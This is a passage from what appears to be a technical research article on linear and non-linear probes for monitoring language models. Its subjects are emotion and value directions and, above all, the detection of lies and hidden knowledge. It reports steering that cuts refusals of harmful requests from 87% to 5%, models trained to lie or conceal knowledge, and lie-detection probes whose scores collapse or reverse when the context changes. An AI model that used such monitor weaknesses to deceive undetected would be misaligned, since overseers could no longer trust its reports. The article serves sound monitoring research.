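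For monitoring, the difference hardly matters, because the safety-relevant effects came from steering along single axes. Steering towards low arousal raised refusals on one set of prompts from 20% to 86%. Steering towards high arousal cut refusals of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 87% to 5%, and also made the model more sycophantic. Steering along random directions had no systematic effect. A monitor for unpleasant or agitated states could therefore use one direction for each, whatever shape the emotions form together.

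*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar arrangement of 171 emotions in a Gemma model without instruction tuning, with valence along the first principal component. However, a plane does not capture everything about emotion. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained embeddings to form a circle. These were easier to interpret than ordinary embeddings but worse at distinguishing fine-grained emotions.

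### Human values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values also uses a circle, with benevolence close to universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction opposite conformity. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer, and made a vector for each of 20 values. After subtracting the average vector from each, they compared the cosine similarity of every pair with the cosine of the angle between the two values on Schwartz's circle, where neighbours are 18 degrees apart.

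In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for vectors made from differences of averages and 0.51 for vectors made with a sparse autoencoder. After instruction tuning, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Vectors optimised to change the model's output had a correlation of at most 0.12 in the base model, although they steered about as well as the others.

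A correlation of 0.51 shows a real tendency but leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranking unexplained. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, also overstates the certainty, because it treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a clearer pattern among ten broader values. Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variation, and the values fell into the groups that the theory predicts.

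Both studies found a circle of directions, not a circle of activations. A text about one day of the week is at one point on the weekday circle, but a text can express benevolence and achievement together, each strongly or weakly. A monitor for "seeks power" can therefore use the direction for power, though it will probably also respond to values near power on the circle, such as achievement.

### Separate stretches and relations between two cycles

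A single threshold cannot pick out "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" if the network represents the days of the week only as a flat circle. The easiest fix is to identify the day first, with one probe for each day, and then check whether it is on a list of those three.

A relation between two cyclic values is harder. Suppose that a monitor has to tell whether today is the same weekday as a deadline, and that the activation is a sum of one part for today, a, and another for the deadline, b. A linear probe's score is then f(a) + g(b), with the constant included in f. To accept matches and reject mismatches, it would need

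f(Mon) + g(Mon) > 0 and f(Tue) + g(Tue) > 0,
f(Mon) + g(Tue) < 0 and f(Tue) + g(Mon) < 0.

The two lines contain the same four terms, so their totals are equal, but the first would have to be positive and the second negative. Adding harmonics doesn't help, because the argument holds for any functions f and g.

A probe can fail in this way and still have high accuracy. Only 7 of the 49 possible pairs of days match, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 86% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, no linear probe of this kind can exceed 75%, because whenever it accepts two matches, it must also accept at least one of the mismatches between those days. For example, if it accepts (Monday, Monday) and (Tuesday, Tuesday), it must also accept (Monday, Tuesday) or (Tuesday, Monday).

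Multiplying the coordinates solves the problem:

cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b = cos(a − b).

The result is 1 when the two days match and at most 0.62 when they differ. A quadratic probe can learn this formula. If the model compares the two days as part of its own computation, a later layer may already contain the answer along one direction, so a linear probe at several layers is worth trying first.

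### When context sets the sign

For the third kind of property, the same score means different things in different contexts. For example, a single direction may be enough to detect whether a statement is false given the role being played, as long as the role stays the same. When the role changes, its scores may be reversed, as happened on opposite day. The fix is to train on both roles or, if that fails, to identify the role and reverse the score when necessary.

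Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) lets researchers measure how much a change of context hurts monitoring. It contains honest and dishonest replies from open-weights models that lie for different reasons. In one setting, a system prompt tells the model to lie. In two others, the user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing something it knows in one and picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in the other.

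In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on lies that four models were instructed to tell. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, the probes scored an average AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of the same type but 0.67 on other types. On multiple-choice lies, they were near chance in Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data made transfer slightly worse on average, presumably because the probes fit the instructed lies more closely.

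In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an outright reversal in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained probes on straightforward lies from another dataset and tested them on models' false denials of dangerous knowledge. Logistic regression probes scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. The Liars' Bench paper had reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

The reversal might come from a truth signal that changes sign under pressure, or the probe might have learned to detect something like a confident, detailed assertion, which in this setting is more typical of honest answers than of denials. A new probe trained on half of these denials scored 0.94–0.95 on the rest, but it used activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

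The labels are also uncertain. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the multiple-choice setting for Llama, its judgements conflicted with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Such errors may explain some of the scores near chance, but not easily a score of 0.13, because random labelling errors push AUROC towards 0.5.

Context can also move all of a probe's scores up or down without reversing them. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, and kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed that knowledge. On these models, the balanced accuracy of one type of probe (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked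 many lies above honest replies, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

Matching the probe to the kind of deception improves detection. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on ten datasets. A standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single probe 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset 0.797. On one dataset of lies under pressure, matching raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. The scores for matched probes are upper limits because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test result. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so one direction was usually enough within a single context.

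The problem also affects detectors other than probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole language models to detect lies, and these scored 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on others. They add that a model playing a role may not be lying when it says something false in character. If such a statement is labelled a lie, a probe can seem to fail only because the label is wrong.

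None of these experiments on emotions, values or lies shows a safety property that a single direction misses because of the property's topology. The measured failures come from narrow training data, misplaced thresholds, doubtful labels and scores that change with context. No one followed a reversed score around a closed loop of contexts.

### When non-linear probes help

Oldfield and colleagues tested a direct extension of the linear probe. Their polynomial probe scores an activation x with

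w₀ + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For activations with 4,096 numbers, each further degree adds about 262,000 weights, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic term. Training adds one degree at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so an operator can stop at the linear score for clear cases and compute the rest only for doubtful ones.

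The probes were trained to recognise harmful prompts, using a dataset of about 87,000 examples. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a probe catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts came from a separate set.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
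|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

In Qwen, the polynomial probe gained nearly two points on validation but almost nothing on the test, which suggests that the extra terms fitted peculiarities of the training data. A simpler quadratic probe gained 1.3 points on validation and lost 0.7 on the test. But the extra terms sometimes transferred well. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, they raised Gemma's F1 score from 46 to 58.

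With little data, results are less predictable, and Oldfield and colleagues warn of overfitting. Moustafa and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, and their quadratic probe lowered the average AUROC from 0.47 to 0.42 in Mistral but raised it from 0.49 to 0.54 in Gemma 2 27B. It did not correct the reversal on false denials in Mistral, where it scored 0.12–0.16.

That failure is expected, because training a quadratic probe on prompts from a single context does not teach it to multiply its truth reading by the context. Adding examples from the second context matters more than adding terms to the probe.

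### Choosing a repair

The weights in the next table are for activations with 4,096 numbers at one layer. All of these readouts take little compute compared with a language model, so the main work is usually getting labelled data.

| Readout | What it repairs | What it needs | Weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | Faint signals, and any question about the angle | A position on the cycle for every training prompt | About 8,200 | Fails on loops without a first harmonic |
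| One probe per value, highest score wins | Several separate stretches | A value for every prompt, but not the order of the values | About 28,700 for seven days | Cannot report values between the labelled ones |
| Quadratic probe of rank 64 | Relations between two values, and signs that depend on a context the activation also contains | Many examples, including every combination that matters | About 266,000 | Overfits small or narrow datasets |
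| Separate probe for each context | Reversed scores and misplaced thresholds | Labelled examples in each context, and a way to recognise the context | About 4,100 per context, plus the context detector | Has no answer for a new context, and can jump where two contexts meet |

For lie detection, Moustafa and colleagues suggest a gate that sends each activation to a specialised probe. The gate can choose the wrong probe, and if the two contexts have opposite signs, that probe gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

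### A test for practitioners

A team that wants to know whether one direction is enough can find out with ordinary tools.

1. Collect labelled prompts that cover the whole cycle in every context that matters. Set aside whole wordings and whole contexts for testing, since a random split would put near-copies of the training prompts in the test set.
2. Train a linear probe. Then train small networks that see the activation only through one weighted sum, then two, then three and so on. Repeat with shuffled labels to see how well each can do by chance.
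3. Plot the error rate against the position on the cycle (the phase), with a separate plot for each context.
4. Calculate the original probe's AUROC separately in each context.
5. Wherever that score is poor, train a new linear probe on examples from that context alone.

If the error on new prompts drops sharply between one weighted sum and two and then levels off, reading the property probably requires a plane. In the plots, errors at the edges of a stretch are ordinary noise. If the probe confuses days on either side of the one it points at, such as Sunday and Tuesday when it points at Monday, it is reading only a cosine. If errors cluster at one place where neighbouring values get very different scores, the readout has a jump there.

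If a probe has a high AUROC in a given context but makes many errors, it needs a new threshold. An AUROC well below 0.5 indicates that the direction has reversed, and one near 0.5 could mean that the direction has rotated or that the activations no longer contain the information. If a new probe trained in that context succeeds, the information is still there, and training a probe on all contexts together will show whether one direction can work for all of them. With only 50 positive and 50 negative examples, chance alone produces AUROCs anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, so results from small samples can be misleading.

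Evaluations should report a probe's accuracy separately for each context. If one prompt in twenty is role-play, a probe that is right on 99% of ordinary prompts but only 10% of role-play prompts still has an overall accuracy of almost 95%.
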